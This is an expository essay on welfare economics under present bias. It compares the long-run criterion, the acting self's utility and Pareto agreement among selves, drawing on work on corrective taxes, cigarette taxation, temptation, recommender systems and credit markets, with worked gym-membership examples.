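O'Donoghue and Rabin show in the 2005 paper that a β of 0.7 can also reflect a different mistake. Someone who underestimates the health costs of potato chips by 30 percent will buy them exactly as if they had a β of 0.7. But this person misjudges the costs in the same way when planning next week's shopping, so they never reverse a plan, and setting β to 1 in a model of present bias would not be the right correction. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice as mistaken when evidence from outside the choice shows that the person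 misread the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which we can recognize as an error without appealing to the preferences of the visitors' earlier selves.

### An answer for every pair

The long-run criterion also has the practical advantage of giving every outcome a number. A program that has to act can therefore always compare two options, and an economist can say how large a loss is as well as who suffers it.

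Suppose a job takes one hour this week and 5 percent longer with each week of delay, up to a deadline in week 52. The reward arrives later and is the same whenever the job is done. With β = 0.95 and δ = 1, next week's effort feels like 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 hours, slightly less than an hour now. A naive person therefore puts the job off every week until the deadline, when it takes about twelve hours. A sophisticated person does it in week 2 because they foresee that waiting would lead to further delay. The long-run loss is about eleven hours for the naive person and three minutes for the sophisticated one.

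O'Donoghue and Rabin proved in 1999 that this pattern is general. When costs are immediate and rewards delayed, even a slight present bias can make a naive person lose nearly as much as the stakes allow, while a sophisticated person's loss shrinks toward zero as the bias does. When rewards are immediate, the results for the two types are reversed.

Long-run utility ranks every option, which is convenient but isn't a reason to think the ranking is correct. The acting self's utility does too. Completeness favors long-run utility only over rules such as the Pareto criterion, which leave some pairs unranked. In the job example, even the Pareto criterion is enough to rank week 1 above week 52, since every self would rather have done the job in week 1.

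### The corrective tax

Economists most often use the long-run criterion to calculate taxes on goods that are pleasant now and harmful later. Suppose a snack gives immediate pleasure v, net of its price, and does harm h one period later. By long-run utility, it is worth buying when v > δh. The self in the shop counts only βδh of the harm and so buys whenever v > βδh.

A tax t that the shopper feels immediately changes the second rule, so that the shopper buys when v − t is greater than βδh. The two rules coincide when

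t = δh − βδh = (1 − β)δh

With h = 10, β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the shopper counts 7 of the 10 units of harm, and a tax of 3 makes up the difference. Without the tax, someone with a net pleasure of 8 would buy the snack at a long-run loss of 2. With it, they don't buy. Someone with a net pleasure of 12 buys either way. The government can return the revenue to everyone in equal shares, so the tax corrects the choice without making people poorer on average.

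The answer changes if people feel the payment later. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that money spent on chips today mostly means giving up something else in the future, so the shopper discounts the price and the tax as well as the harm. With a price of p, a health cost of c, an immediate pleasure of v before paying, and δ = 1, the shopper buys when v > β(c + p + t), although they should buy only when v > c + p. The corrective tax becomes

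t = ((1 − β)/β)(c + p)

With c = 10, p = 5 and β = 0.7, the tax comes to about 6.4, more than twice the earlier figure. It has to be larger because the shopper discounts the tax too, and because it must also make up for the part of the price that the shopper ignores. To copy this correction, a learner would need information about when the shopper feels a payment.

Governments set one tax for everyone, including people without present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that some tax is still worthwhile if everyone counts equally. Among people without present bias, a small tax ε deters only those who barely wanted the chips, and each of them loses at most ε. The tax also deters present-biased people who were about to make a real mistake, and each of them gains about (1 − β)(c + p).

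They calculate example taxes for a case where the health cost is twice the price and tastes are spread evenly. If half the population has β = 0.95 and the other half has no bias, the best tax is 7.5 percent of the price. If the biased half has β = 0.90, it is 14.9 percent. A learner with a reliable estimate of one user's β wouldn't need to compromise between biased and unbiased people, but β would be just as hard to estimate.

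O'Donoghue and Rabin also describe a scheme that doesn't require the government to know who enjoys chips more. The government sets a high tax on chips and sells a one-cent license in advance that exempts the buyer from the tax. With the numbers above, a person who gets a pleasure of 16 from chips buys the license, because 16 exceeds the full cost of 15. A person who gets 12 doesn't buy it, and the tax then keeps them from buying chips in the shop. Each person ends up with what they wanted in advance. Even naive people choose correctly, because the license costs almost nothing and they don't have to foresee a lapse. The scheme works less well when people forget to buy the license or don't know what they will want.

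A program could do something similar by asking the gym member the night before whether to send the car, and making it awkward to cancel. The member's answer would reveal the long-run ranking for that one choice without a full estimate of u. The programmer would still be choosing to let the evening's answer override the morning's.

### What the criterion does to a cigarette tax

Gruber and Koszegi applied the long-run criterion to smoking. Economists had usually followed Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, in which smokers fully account for future harm and craving. In that model, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the cost smokers impose on other people. The Congressional Research Service put this cost at only 37 cents a pack in 1995, partly because smokers who die early collect less in pensions. Average taxes were already 76 cents, so cigarettes looked overtaxed.

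Gruber and Koszegi kept addiction in the model, added present bias, and judged the results by the smoker's long-run utility. The optimal tax was at least $1 a pack higher than in the standard model. In an article for NIHCM, a health policy foundation, Gruber gave a figure of $5 to $10 a pack from his work with Koszegi. The wide range reflects how much the result depends on estimated inputs, including the value smokers place on the years they lose.

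The criterion also changes who seems to bear the tax. Cigarettes took 3.2 percent of income in the poorest quarter of American households and 0.4 percent in the richest, so the tax looks harsh on the poor. But poorer smokers cut back more when the price rises. If cutting back raises their long-run utility, they gain more from the tax, and Gruber and Koszegi find that for most plausible parameter values the tax favors the poor.

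Results based on the long-run criterion are advice to lawmakers, who may not accept that criterion. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with German legislators and found no support for it in how the legislators resolved conflicts within one person's preferences. Economists therefore can't present the criterion as the policymaker's own view, though this finding doesn't show that it's wrong.

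### Nobody lives in the imaginary period

Critics object that no actual self has these preferences. Caliendo and Findley (2014) quote several of these critics in *Commitment and Welfare*. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer mock a planner who protects "nonexistent former selves", and Ariel Rubinstein asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for welfare.

The objection has more force if gym membership costs 3 instead of 1. The long-run utility of joining and exercising would fall from 3 to 1, so it would still be positive. But self 0 would value the plan at −3 + ½(−8 + 12) = −1, and self 1 values exercising at −8 + ½(12) = −2. Only self 2, who receives the benefit of 12 without paying or exercising, is in favor. A program that signed the person up would overrule both the self who pays and the self who exercises.

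The best reply is that the self in the imaginary period resembles many real ones. A week before day 0, the same person would have valued the whole plan at ½(−3 − 8 + 12) = 0.5 and agreed to it. Every real self ranks choices that lie entirely in the future as the long-run self does, and the period is imaginary only because the example starts on day 0. Gruber and Koszegi defend the criterion by arguing that a smoker who voted today on a tax that begins tomorrow would judge it by long-run utility. They add that using the current self's utility would lower the best tax only somewhat, unless β is very small.

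Bernheim and Rangel reach nearly the same conclusion without calling β a mistake. They consider only decisions that settle a whole spending plan at once, not those made in stages. Under that restriction, when someone divides a fixed sum over a lifetime, the only plan that nobody can improve on is the first self's favorite. That self overweights only the first period, so if the periods are short, the plan is close to the long-run self's. But the first self prevails because nobody knows how later selves value the past, so the result gives no reason to think that the first self has better judgment.

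Caliendo and Findley answer the critics by looking at repeated choices. In one example, a tree bears a fruit every period, and the person can eat it unripe or wait one period until it is ripe and twice as good. With β = 0.4, each self eats the fruit unripe. If there are only two periods in which to act, a binding plan to wait makes the first self worse off. With three or more, every self prefers the plan to having none, however much it values the past, because it gains more from the other selves' patience than it loses by waiting.

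The same thing happens at the gym if the person can exercise every day, with the usual effort of 8 and a benefit of 12 the next day. Ignoring the membership fee, the first self loses 2 from today's session and gains ½(−8 + 12) = 2 from each later one, so with at least three sessions it is better off always going than never going. Later selves do better still, since each also receives the benefit of the previous day's session.

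This result answers the complaint that the criterion sacrifices later selves to an earlier one, at least for habits. It doesn't fully justify ordering the car on any given morning, because today's self would most like to skip today and have all the other selves go, and a program that orders the car prevents that. The result also assumes that people are sophisticated, and it compares the long-run plan only with no restraint at all.

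### Why keep δ?

The long-run criterion discards β and keeps δ. This may seem arbitrary, since both make a person care less about something merely because it comes later.

Defenders of the long-run criterion can point to Strotz's finding that steady discounting never leads a person to abandon a plan. So δ creates no conflict between selves, whereas β creates the conflict that the criterion is supposed to resolve. This is a principled reason to treat δ and β differently, but it makes consistency the test of a good preference. Someone who cares half as much about each year as about the one before will never break a plan and will reach old age with almost nothing saved, yet by the long-run criterion this person has done well.

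This distinction matters when Gruber and Koszegi ask how cigarette taxes affect the poor. If poorer smokers are more impatient because their β is lower, a tax helps them more because it corrects a larger bias. If their δ is lower instead, the tax helps them less because their long-run utility puts less weight on the damage to their health.

Estimates of the two numbers are often too weak to rely on this heavily, as in the simulations by Abbring and colleagues. The length of a period in the model also affects the estimates. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in their 2015 survey that monthly records may reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias. A model with month-long periods would then show very strong impatience and poorly predict how the person chooses between something now and something a month from now.

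They recommend looking at two kinds of decision together. For example, credit-card borrowing to pay for things today depends heavily on β, while saving for retirement depends mainly on δ. The learner would need to see both which classes the gym member books for next month and whether they go this morning.

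## When could the present-biased self be the right one to serve?

Suppose the learner observes the gym member book a class for next month and then stay in bed on the morning of the class. The long-run criterion treats the booking as the better guide to the member's welfare. But in bed, the member knows things they could only guess at when booking, such as how tired they are. If the present-biased self is the right one to serve, the learner should keep β in the utility it outputs.

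### At arm's length or in the moment

Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who prefers y to x the day before and x to y on the day itself. Some would trust the earlier choice, because whatever causes lapses of self-control doesn't affect a person choosing in advance. Others would trust the later one, because people may think about a reward too abstractly in advance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Each side discards half of the evidence, and the choices alone can't establish which half to discard.

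Asking people which of their own choices should count doesn't settle which self to serve, because their answer, which Bernheim and Rangel call a meta-choice, is itself made at a distance from the moment of consumption. Deciding whether to trust the meta-choice would take another meta-choice, and so on, with no natural place to stop. The answers at different levels might also contradict each other.

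A program could avoid choosing between selves by giving each one what it wants at the time, booking the class and later canceling the car whenever the member asks. Bernheim and Rangel note that no economist working on time consistency has adopted this standard. Their reason is that how the time of a choice matters depends on who is choosing. Six in the morning doesn't affect the choice of a program ordering a car as it affects the choice of a member lying in a warm bed.

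Eating when hungry and eating when full are different outcomes, so a person can decide in advance to eat if hungry, and their selves need not disagree. This weakens the case for serving the present-biased self, because people can plan in the same way for much of what they learn in the moment. If a gym member wakes up with a sore knee, the self who booked the class would probably agree to skip it. A program can therefore serve the long-run self and still cancel the car to the class.

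The acting self has a special claim to be served only if it understands something the earlier self could not have taken into account even when told, such as how bad the effort feels. That may well be true of some efforts and pleasures, but we can't distinguish it from temptation by looking only at choices.

### Present bias without a mistake

A second argument for keeping β is that it can come from caring coherently about one's own future. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, give the example of a trip to Hawaii that you have just won and will take in two weeks. Next week's self will be better off for having the trip ahead, but the usual formula counts only the enjoyment of the trip itself, as if today's self didn't know that next week's self will also look to the future.

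They therefore separate per-period utility u from well-being U, which also includes the person's concern for what lies ahead. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, had earlier worked out what follows if a person cares about well-being on every future day, with a weight that shrinks steadily by a factor α:

U(0) = u(0) + αU(1) + α²U(2) + α³U(3) + ...

Nothing here gives extra weight to the present. One can find how much the enjoyment on day 3 matters today by counting the routes through which it reaches today's self.

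- Today's self cares directly about well-being on day 3.
- Today's self cares about day 1, and day 1's self cares about day 3.
- Today's self cares about day 2, and day 2's self cares about day 3.
- Today's self cares about day 1, whose self cares about day 2, whose self cares about day 3.

Each route carries a weight of α³, so the total is 4α³. There is one route to day 1, there are two to day 2, and the number doubles with each further day. The weight on per-period utility t days away is therefore

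2^(t−1) × α^t = ½(2α)^t

This is the (β, δ) formula with β = ½ and δ = 2α.

When α = ½, δ is 1 and the person matches the gym member from the earlier example. If they join and exercise, self 2 has a well-being of 12, self 1 has −8 + ½(12) = −2, and self 0 has −1 + ½(−2) + ¼(12) = 1. The (β, δ) formula gave the same values, but here no self has made a mistake. Self 0 favors exercise because the health benefit counts twice for self 0, once through self 1's well-being and once directly through self 2's.

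Galperti and Strulovici prove that anyone who cares directly about their well-being beyond the next period must be time-inconsistent. An exponential discounter avoids this only by caring directly about the next period's well-being and no other. If generations cared about each other this way, your grandparents would care about you only because your happiness makes your parents happy. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, so its ideal is a person with a rather narrow concern for their own future.

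More generally, if the weight on well-being t periods ahead is γα^t, then

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α

When γ is 1, β is ½, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull treat as the neutral point. When β is below ½, the weights on well-being favor the current self, and when it is above ½, they favor future selves. One estimate from annual American data, β = 0.55 and δ = 0.96, implies weights of about 0.53 on next year's well-being and 0.23 on the following year's, which slightly favor the future. The gym members Carrera and colleagues studied also had an average β of 0.55, so on this reading a program would have no bias to correct.

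Galperti and Strulovici conclude that the (β, δ) utility, judged from the start, is a more reasonable welfare criterion than exponential utility. By that criterion, a program should not sign the gym member up when membership costs 3, although joining would raise long-run utility. But the criterion is only the first self's utility. Once the person has joined, self 0 wants the car and self 1 doesn't. Both have coherent reasons, and the construction gives no reason to side with self 1.

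The construction shows that β need not be an error, but an error would produce the same behavior. Galperti and Strulovici interpret γ as how vividly the person imagines future well-being, and suggest that advertising campaigns could raise it. If a low γ is a failure of imagination, β below ½ looks like a mistake again.

The result also depends on how the model divides time. *Discounting and Future Selves* (2002), Sáez-Martí and Weibull's revised version of their paper, considers a person whose immediate period covers two decisions instead of one. Suppose the gym member decides every half day but counts the whole of today in full. The weights on per-period utility are then 1 now, 1 in half a day and ½ in a full day. These weights require a weight of ½ − 1² = −½ on well-being a full day ahead, so the member would have to want tomorrow's self to be badly off, which few people would call a coherent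 concern for the future.

### What it costs to resist

Neither the acting self's utility nor long-run utility includes the strain of resisting a temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model that does. A person first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from the set. Each option has a value u, by which the person would rank it if committed to it, and a temptation value v. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and the whole set is worth

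max(u + v) − max v

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) offers a time-consistent alternative to the (β, δ) model. In it, the value of a set of options equals the u of the chosen option minus a cost of self-control, which is the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one the person picks. The model allows for the same reversals, but people can also resist temptation. Their ranking of sets doesn't change over time, so an economist doesn't have to choose between selves.

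Suppose that on day 1 going to the gym has u = 4 and no temptation, while staying home has u = 0 and v = 3. The sum u + v is 4 for going and 3 for staying home, so the member goes. But resisting the temptation to stay home lowers their utility by 3, leaving 1. If staying home has v = 6 instead, the member stays home, doesn't resist the temptation and gets 0.

Suppose the program in this second case adds a penalty that lowers the u of staying home by 3 but leaves the temptation as strong as before. Staying home then scores −3 + 6 = 3, which is less than 4, so the member goes. Long-run utility rises from 0 to 4, but resisting a temptation of 6 leaves the member with −2, which is worse than if the program had done nothing. If the program had removed the option of staying home, the member would have had the full 4.

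A program that counts gym visits, or even long-run utility, would rate the penalty and the removal as equally good. Telling them apart requires knowing which options the member had to turn down and how tempting they were. One sign of temptation is that people will pay to remove an option they wouldn't have taken. The member who resists a temptation of 3 and always goes to the gym would still give up as much as 3 to make staying home impossible.

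This is a reason to count the acting self's welfare, because that self bears the burden of resisting. But the program need not do whatever that self wants, since in the example the best result comes from removing the tempting option.

### When the moment misleads

Some immediate choices are clearly poor guides to welfare. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice when outside evidence shows that the person misread the options, and they apply this rule to addiction. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict which rewards and uses them to forecast how good an option will be. They argue that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction when the person meets cues associated with the drug. Choices made around those cues then rely on bad forecasts, whether or not the system also plays a role in pleasure. They therefore recommend judging the person's welfare by choices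 made under other conditions, such as advance commitments.

This evidence is more useful than the fact that a smoker's morning and evening selves disagree, because it points to a specific fault in one of them. But it applies to particular cues and drugs. Someone who prefers bed to the gym may have no such malfunction, so a learner can't extend the argument to all present bias.

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks when measurements of the brain can support such an argument, and sets four conditions:

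- The measurement must track the quantity it is supposed to track, across several tasks and not just one.
- The data must rule out other models of the decision that would imply a different welfare judgment, or the researcher must acknowledge those models.
- The researcher must state and defend the welfare criterion.
- Anyone who uses the evidence for policy must explain how it would work in practice, including whether it is legitimate to classify people by their brains.

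When these conditions hold, brain data can help the learner distinguish between models that predict the same choices, because those models may predict different brain signals. Brain data can also show when a cue is having its effect, which people often can't report accurately afterward. However, Zhu shows that no data, from choices or from the brain, determine the welfare criterion. A scan might show that a smoker's forecast is wrong when they see a cigarette, but it can't show that a smoker with a correct forecast should give next year as much weight as today.

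### Serving whoever is acting

Online platforms often come close to serving the acting self, because they recommend whatever keeps people watching or clicking. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills the bowl after seeing that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

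In their model, a user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. Each item on the platform gives system 2 an average value of v while the user is still interested, and using the platform costs W per item in other things the user could be doing. After each item, interest continues with probability q. If an item also appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants. The expected number of items in a visit is

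1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected utility for system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second part of each formula covers the items the user watches after losing interest. If the expected utility is negative, system 2 doesn't open the platform.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the items harder to stop watching has the following effect.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Items per visit | Utility for system 2 |
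|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that maximizes visit length always leaves the user with zero utility. Visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats time spent as a measure of their happiness. It can't detect this mistake from visit length alone. If it had instead raised q to 0.9 and kept p at 0, visits would also have lasted 10 items, but the user's utility would have been 10.

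Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with system 2, so their model doesn't prove that system 2 is the right self to serve. Time spent is also a crude measure of what the acting self wants. A person with β = ½ still gives the future half weight, while system 1 gives it none. But in the model, giving in to each impulse can fail even by the user's own standards at the time, because a user who opens the platform at p = 5/6 already expects to gain nothing.

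A program meant to serve the long-run self still has to account for the acting self. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Their recommender scores each item for enrichment and temptation, and assumes the user chooses by a weighted average of the two. Suppose the weights are equal, and a documentary has 10 for enrichment and 0 for temptation, a good drama has 6 and 6, and scrolling on the phone has 2 and 9. The averages are 5, 6 and 5.5. If the recommender suggests the documentary, the user scrolls on the phone instead and gets an enrichment of 2. If it suggests the drama, they watch it and get 6. For a student who should be studying for an exam, it may be best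 to recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues estimate the two values by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterward, assuming that people think more carefully when rating than when choosing. This assumption already favors the reflective self, so the ratings can't be neutral evidence about which self to serve.

If the program doesn't make this correction, the user has to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who wants calm music while working but listens longer when the platform recommends a favorite artist, and longer sessions earn the platform more. If they play ten tracks when they accept the artist and five when they accept calm music, the platform will keep recommending the artist unless they accept that recommendation less than half as often as the calm one. To get calm music, the reflective side has to keep turning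 down music that the other side enjoys.

### The same loans, judged twice

The choice of self can reverse a conclusion about a whole market. In 2010, Paul Heidhues and Botond Koszegi modeled competing lenders who offer good terms for early repayment and large penalties for falling behind. Present-biased borrowers expect to repay early, but they fall behind and pay the penalties. By the long-run self's preferences, they borrow too much and repay too late, so they consume too early.

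*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) replaces present bias with a discount factor that varies from period to period. The borrower knows they may turn out patient or impatient, plans for both, and follows the plan. In the version closest to the earlier work, the borrower is always impatient but believes there is some chance of being patient, while lenders know the truth. The contracts are much like those in the earlier work, with an option for patient borrowers that the borrower never uses and worse terms for the option they do use.

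This borrower's preferences are time-consistent, so there is no separate long-run self. Chatterjee and Garrett judge the contracts by realized preferences, meaning the discount factor the borrower turns out to have. By that standard, consumption comes too late. Lenders compete for customers who expect to be more patient than they will be, so they design loans for the person the borrower expects to be. If the borrower thinks discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 are equally likely, the timing of consumption roughly suits someone with a factor of 0.65, although the borrower's true factor is always 0.4.

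Chatterjee and Garrett reverse Heidhues and Koszegi's (2010) conclusion that consumption comes too early, but only under a different welfare standard and a different account of why borrowers are impatient. The 2010 result still holds by the long-run criterion. Chatterjee and Garrett's finding also conflicts with that of Daniel Gottlieb and Xingtan Zhang (2021), who showed that the timing of consumption is nearly efficient by the long-run criterion for naive borrowers with long contracts. Chatterjee and Garrett get a similar result when they use the average factor, 0.65 in the example. When they use the true factor, under certain conditions on income and the interest rate, a loss remains however long the contract is.

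Heidhues and Koszegi considered rules that could help borrowers, but in Chatterjee and Garrett's model, if borrowers judge their own future patience correctly, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders can't make them better off.

A learner could mistake a borrower whose impatience varies for a present-biased one. Suppose someone knows that their discount factor is 0.4 three quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. Offered 50 units of utility now or 100 next period, they take the 50 three quarters of the time. Offered the same choice for a later date, they always prefer the 100, because their average factor of 0.525 makes it worth 52.5 to them. This looks like present bias, but their earlier selves planned to take the 50 whenever the factor was 0.4. A learner that fitted a β to these choices and then set it to 1 would overrule a decision that none of the person's selves regards as a mistake.

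## What can be said if only agreement among the selves counts?

A learner that outputs long-run utility sets aside the acting self's preferences, while one that outputs the acting self's utility sets aside the preferences of all the other selves. A more cautious learner could rank two paths only when no self would object to the ranking.

Counting only agreement among the selves means treating one person's selves as economists usually treat the members of a society under the Pareto criterion. If one option is better than another for some selves but worse for even one, the criterion does not rank the two, however small the loss and however large the gains.

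### One objection is enough

A learner that has fitted u, β and δ can apply the criterion by computing each path's value to each self, then comparing the paths self by self.

In the gym example, not buying a membership is better than buying one and staying home, because self 0 is better off and the other selves are indifferent. Compared with not buying, buying and exercising makes self 0 better off by 1 and self 2 by 12, but self 1 worse off by 2, so the criterion doesn't rank the two. It also can't rank exercising above staying home, the choice the program faces on the morning of day 1, because self 1 is worse off exercising.

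The learner can at least be fairly sure that the car is unranked, because members A and B, who behave identically, both have a self 1 who values exercising at −2 and a self 2 who gains from it. For other pairs, the learner still needs to know whether it is observing A or B. A is better off not joining than joining and staying home, while B, who enjoys having joined, is better off joining and staying home than not joining.

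The criterion ranks more pairs of options when the same choice recurs, as in saving. Caliendo and Findley trace its use there to *Intertemporally Inconsistent Preferences and the Rate of Consumption* (1979), in which Steven Goldman studied selves who take turns consuming from one stored good. In 1996, Laibson argued that, with an infinite horizon, every self is better off at the saving rate the first self would commit to than at the rate they reach without commitment. Two years later, Laibson, Andrea Repetto and Jeremy Tobacman calculated how much selves of different ages would gain if the person followed an exponential discounter's plan.

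Borissov and colleagues find the same pattern when each self adopts the constant saving rate it would want every later self to adopt too. This rate is higher than the one sophisticated people choose, and the resulting path is better by the Pareto criterion. As with daily gym sessions, each self gives something up once and gains from the restraint of all the others.

### What a self makes of its past

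The table of gym utilities counts only a self's own day and the days after it. Phelps and Pollak made the same assumption for generations, and Laibson and his co-authors made it for the selves of one person. The assumption is natural for generations, since people don't experience their ancestors' consumption, but less natural for a person who remembers their own past consumption.

Choices can't test the assumption, but it strongly affects the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel point out that consuming everything in the last period is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan helps one self without hurting another. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to spend over three years and saves all of it for the third. Any other plan leaves less for the third year and so hurts the last self, who cares only about that year.

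Even when β = 1, the criterion can't rank anything above this plan, though a time-consistent person would think it terrible and would never choose it. Ideally, a welfare criterion for present-biased people would give the ordinary answers once the bias was gone, as long-run utility does but the Pareto criterion in this form doesn't.

Even a time-consistent person's selves disagree about the past. Caplin and Leahy (2000) show in *The Social Discount Rate* that, for the selves to agree, someone who gives next year δ times the weight of this year would have to give last year 1/δ times the weight of this year, and so on back. A thirty-year-old would then care more about an apple eaten at age three than about one to eat today.

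Caplin and Leahy think it far more plausible that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant chore last week than have to do it tonight. Forgetting is also a reason to discount the past, much as mortality is a reason to discount the future. They cite a 1992 finding that people looking back on their lives most regretted not spending more time on education, which has its burdens early and its rewards late. This fits their view, though people might equally regret a lack of schooling because they had misjudged what it was worth.

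The less the selves care about the past, the more the range of Pareto optimal plans expands to include plans with later consumption. Caplin and Leahy show that the plan a time-consistent person follows is the most present-oriented one in this range.

They also suggest an indirect way to measure how people value the past. Legislators seeking re-election should aim to please voters as they will feel on election day, so changes in legislators' voting records as a term runs out might show how heavily voters discount earlier years. But this would measure what voters reward, which may differ from what makes their lives go better.

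It also matters what a self's utility stands for. On one view, which Caplin and Leahy associate with the economist William Stanley Jevons, it is the happiness the person feels that day, including happiness from memories and anticipation. On another view, associated with Paul Samuelson, a person enjoys only what happens that day, and the self's utility expresses its judgment of how much each day should count. On Samuelson's view, self 1 suffers an effort of 8, and the −2 expresses its judgment that the health benefit isn't worth the effort. A rule that lets any one self block a ranking seems easier to defend if the −2 is a harm than if it is an opinion.

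### Long-run utility as a sum over selves

If selves do ignore the past, the Pareto criterion and long-run utility are closely related. Let V(t) be long-run utility counted from day t onward, and let U(t) be the utility of self t in the (β, δ) formula. Both include u(t) in full, and they differ only in the weight they put on the rest:

V(t) = u(t) + δV(t+1)

U(t) = u(t) + βδV(t+1)

Subtracting one from the other gives

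V(t) = U(t) + δ(1 − β)V(t+1)

The same equation holds for V(t+1), V(t+2) and so on. Substituting them in turn gives

V(0) = U(0) + δ(1 − β)U(1) + [δ(1 − β)]²U(2) + ...

Long-run utility is therefore a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, in which self t has weight [δ(1 − β)]^t. In the gym example, δ(1 − β) is ½, so the long-run utility of buying and exercising is 1 + ½(−2) + ¼(12) = 3, as in the last column of the table.

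Long-run utility is a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, and when β is below 1 all the weights are positive. Any change that helps at least one self and hurts none therefore raises long-run utility. The converse fails, because buying and exercising raises long-run utility from 0 to 3 but leaves self 1 worse off. A learner undecided between the two criteria can accept any ranking the Pareto criterion gives, since the long-run criterion gives the same one.

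This is also another answer to the complaint that nobody has the long-run self's preferences. If membership costs 3, the selves value buying and exercising at −1, −2 and 12. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the sum is −1 − 1 + 3 = 1. The long-run criterion favors the plan because self 2's weighted gain is larger than the other two selves' weighted losses. But β and δ alone fix the weights. With δ = 1, self 1 has a weight of 0.1 if β is 0.9 and 0.5 if β is ½, and it is hard to see why a later self should matter more just because the person is more present-biased. Someone who wants to add up the selves' utilities could choose quite different weights.

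The result also depends on selves ignoring the past. Suppose a night out brings pleasure of 5 today and misery of 8 tomorrow, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Self 0 values it at 5 − ½(8) = 1. Self 1 would normally object, but if self 1 enjoyed the memory twice as much as self 0 enjoyed the night, self 1 would value the night out at 10 − 8 = 2. Both selves would then favor it, although it lowers long-run utility by 3.

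Economists usually call an outcome efficient when no available alternative improves on it. In that sense, a path with the highest long-run utility must be Pareto efficient, since any Pareto improvement on it would have even higher long-run utility. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, seems to reverse this implication by stating that efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion. The gym example is a counterexample to Kang's version. Not buying is Pareto efficient because neither of the other paths is better for every self, but its long-run utility is 0 when the person could have had 3.

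Kang's claim follows from the weighted sum if "efficiency" describes a change that makes things better. Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, extend the result to a wider family of discount functions. They say the result supports Pareto-improving policies by showing that they "improve normative preferences as well," meaning the preferences of the long-term perspective.

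Kang (2021), in *Pareto-improving tax policies under hyperbolic discounting*, shows that consumption taxes, income subsidies or capital subsidies can raise both the utilities of present-biased selves and exponentially discounted utility. In the (β, δ) model with selves who ignore the past, the gain in exponentially discounted utility follows from the gains to the selves. It is harder to find a tax that no self objects to, because a tax helps a self by restraining later ones. The last self has no later selves to restrain, so it benefits only if the government returns enough of the money or earlier restraint has left it more to spend.

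### Allowing for any attitude to the past

Bernheim and Rangel's own solution assumes nothing about how selves value the past. They add a term for earlier consumption to each self's utility, and call a plan a robust optimum only if it is Pareto optimal whatever form those terms take. A plan is therefore ruled out if every self would prefer the same alternative under even one choice of these terms.

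Robustness rules out saving everything for the last period, because the first self would rather spread the spending and later selves could value past consumption enough to agree.

Buying and exercising is the only one of the three gym paths that survives. It rules out not buying, because self 0 prefers it, self 2 gains from it, and one can suppose that self 1's pride in having joined outweighs a loss of 2. Not buying in turn rules out buying and staying home. Nothing rules out buying and exercising, because self 0 likes it best and has no past that could change that preference.

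If membership costs 3, not buying becomes the only robust optimum. Self 0 now prefers not buying, which gives it 0 rather than −1, and so does self 1. Self 2 would lose a health benefit of 12, but one can suppose that it minds the earlier cost and effort so much that it would give up the benefit to undo them. This possibility is enough to rule out buying and exercising. The robust version thus ranks not buying above a path with higher long-run utility, which the ordinary Pareto criterion could never do.

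In both cases the first self's preference prevails, because only its objections can't be removed by supposing something about its past. Bernheim and Rangel prove in their Theorem 12 that the robust optima are the same plans one gets by respecting only choices that settle everything at once. But that equivalence doesn't make the suppositions more believable. Even modest evidence that people don't resent their past exercise this much could let a learner rule out the strangest attitudes, and self 2's 12 would then count again.

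The first self's advantage also ends once the person has joined the gym. On the morning of day 1, the person has paid the fee whether or not they go, so self 1's past is the same either way, and no attitude toward that past can change self 1's preference for staying in bed. Going and staying home are then both robust optima. Bernheim and Rangel note that, in general, the first self's plan stays optimal as time passes, but other plans become optimal too.

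Caliendo and Findley test a range of ordinary attitudes toward the past rather than far-fetched ones. They simulate a naive saver from age 25 to 80. The saver discounts hyperbolically, earns a steady income for forty years, and receives 40 percent of it afterward. They compare the saver's actual path with the plan made at 25, assuming in turn that selves ignore the past, discount it as steeply as the future, and count it in full.

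For each self, they calculate what share of the utility gap between the actual path and that self's ideal path would have closed if the person had kept to the original plan. For the first self, the share is 100 percent by definition. The smallest share for any self is 6 percent if selves ignore the past, 23 percent if they discount it like the future and 30 percent if they count it in full. So under all three assumptions, every self prefers the original plan to the actual path.

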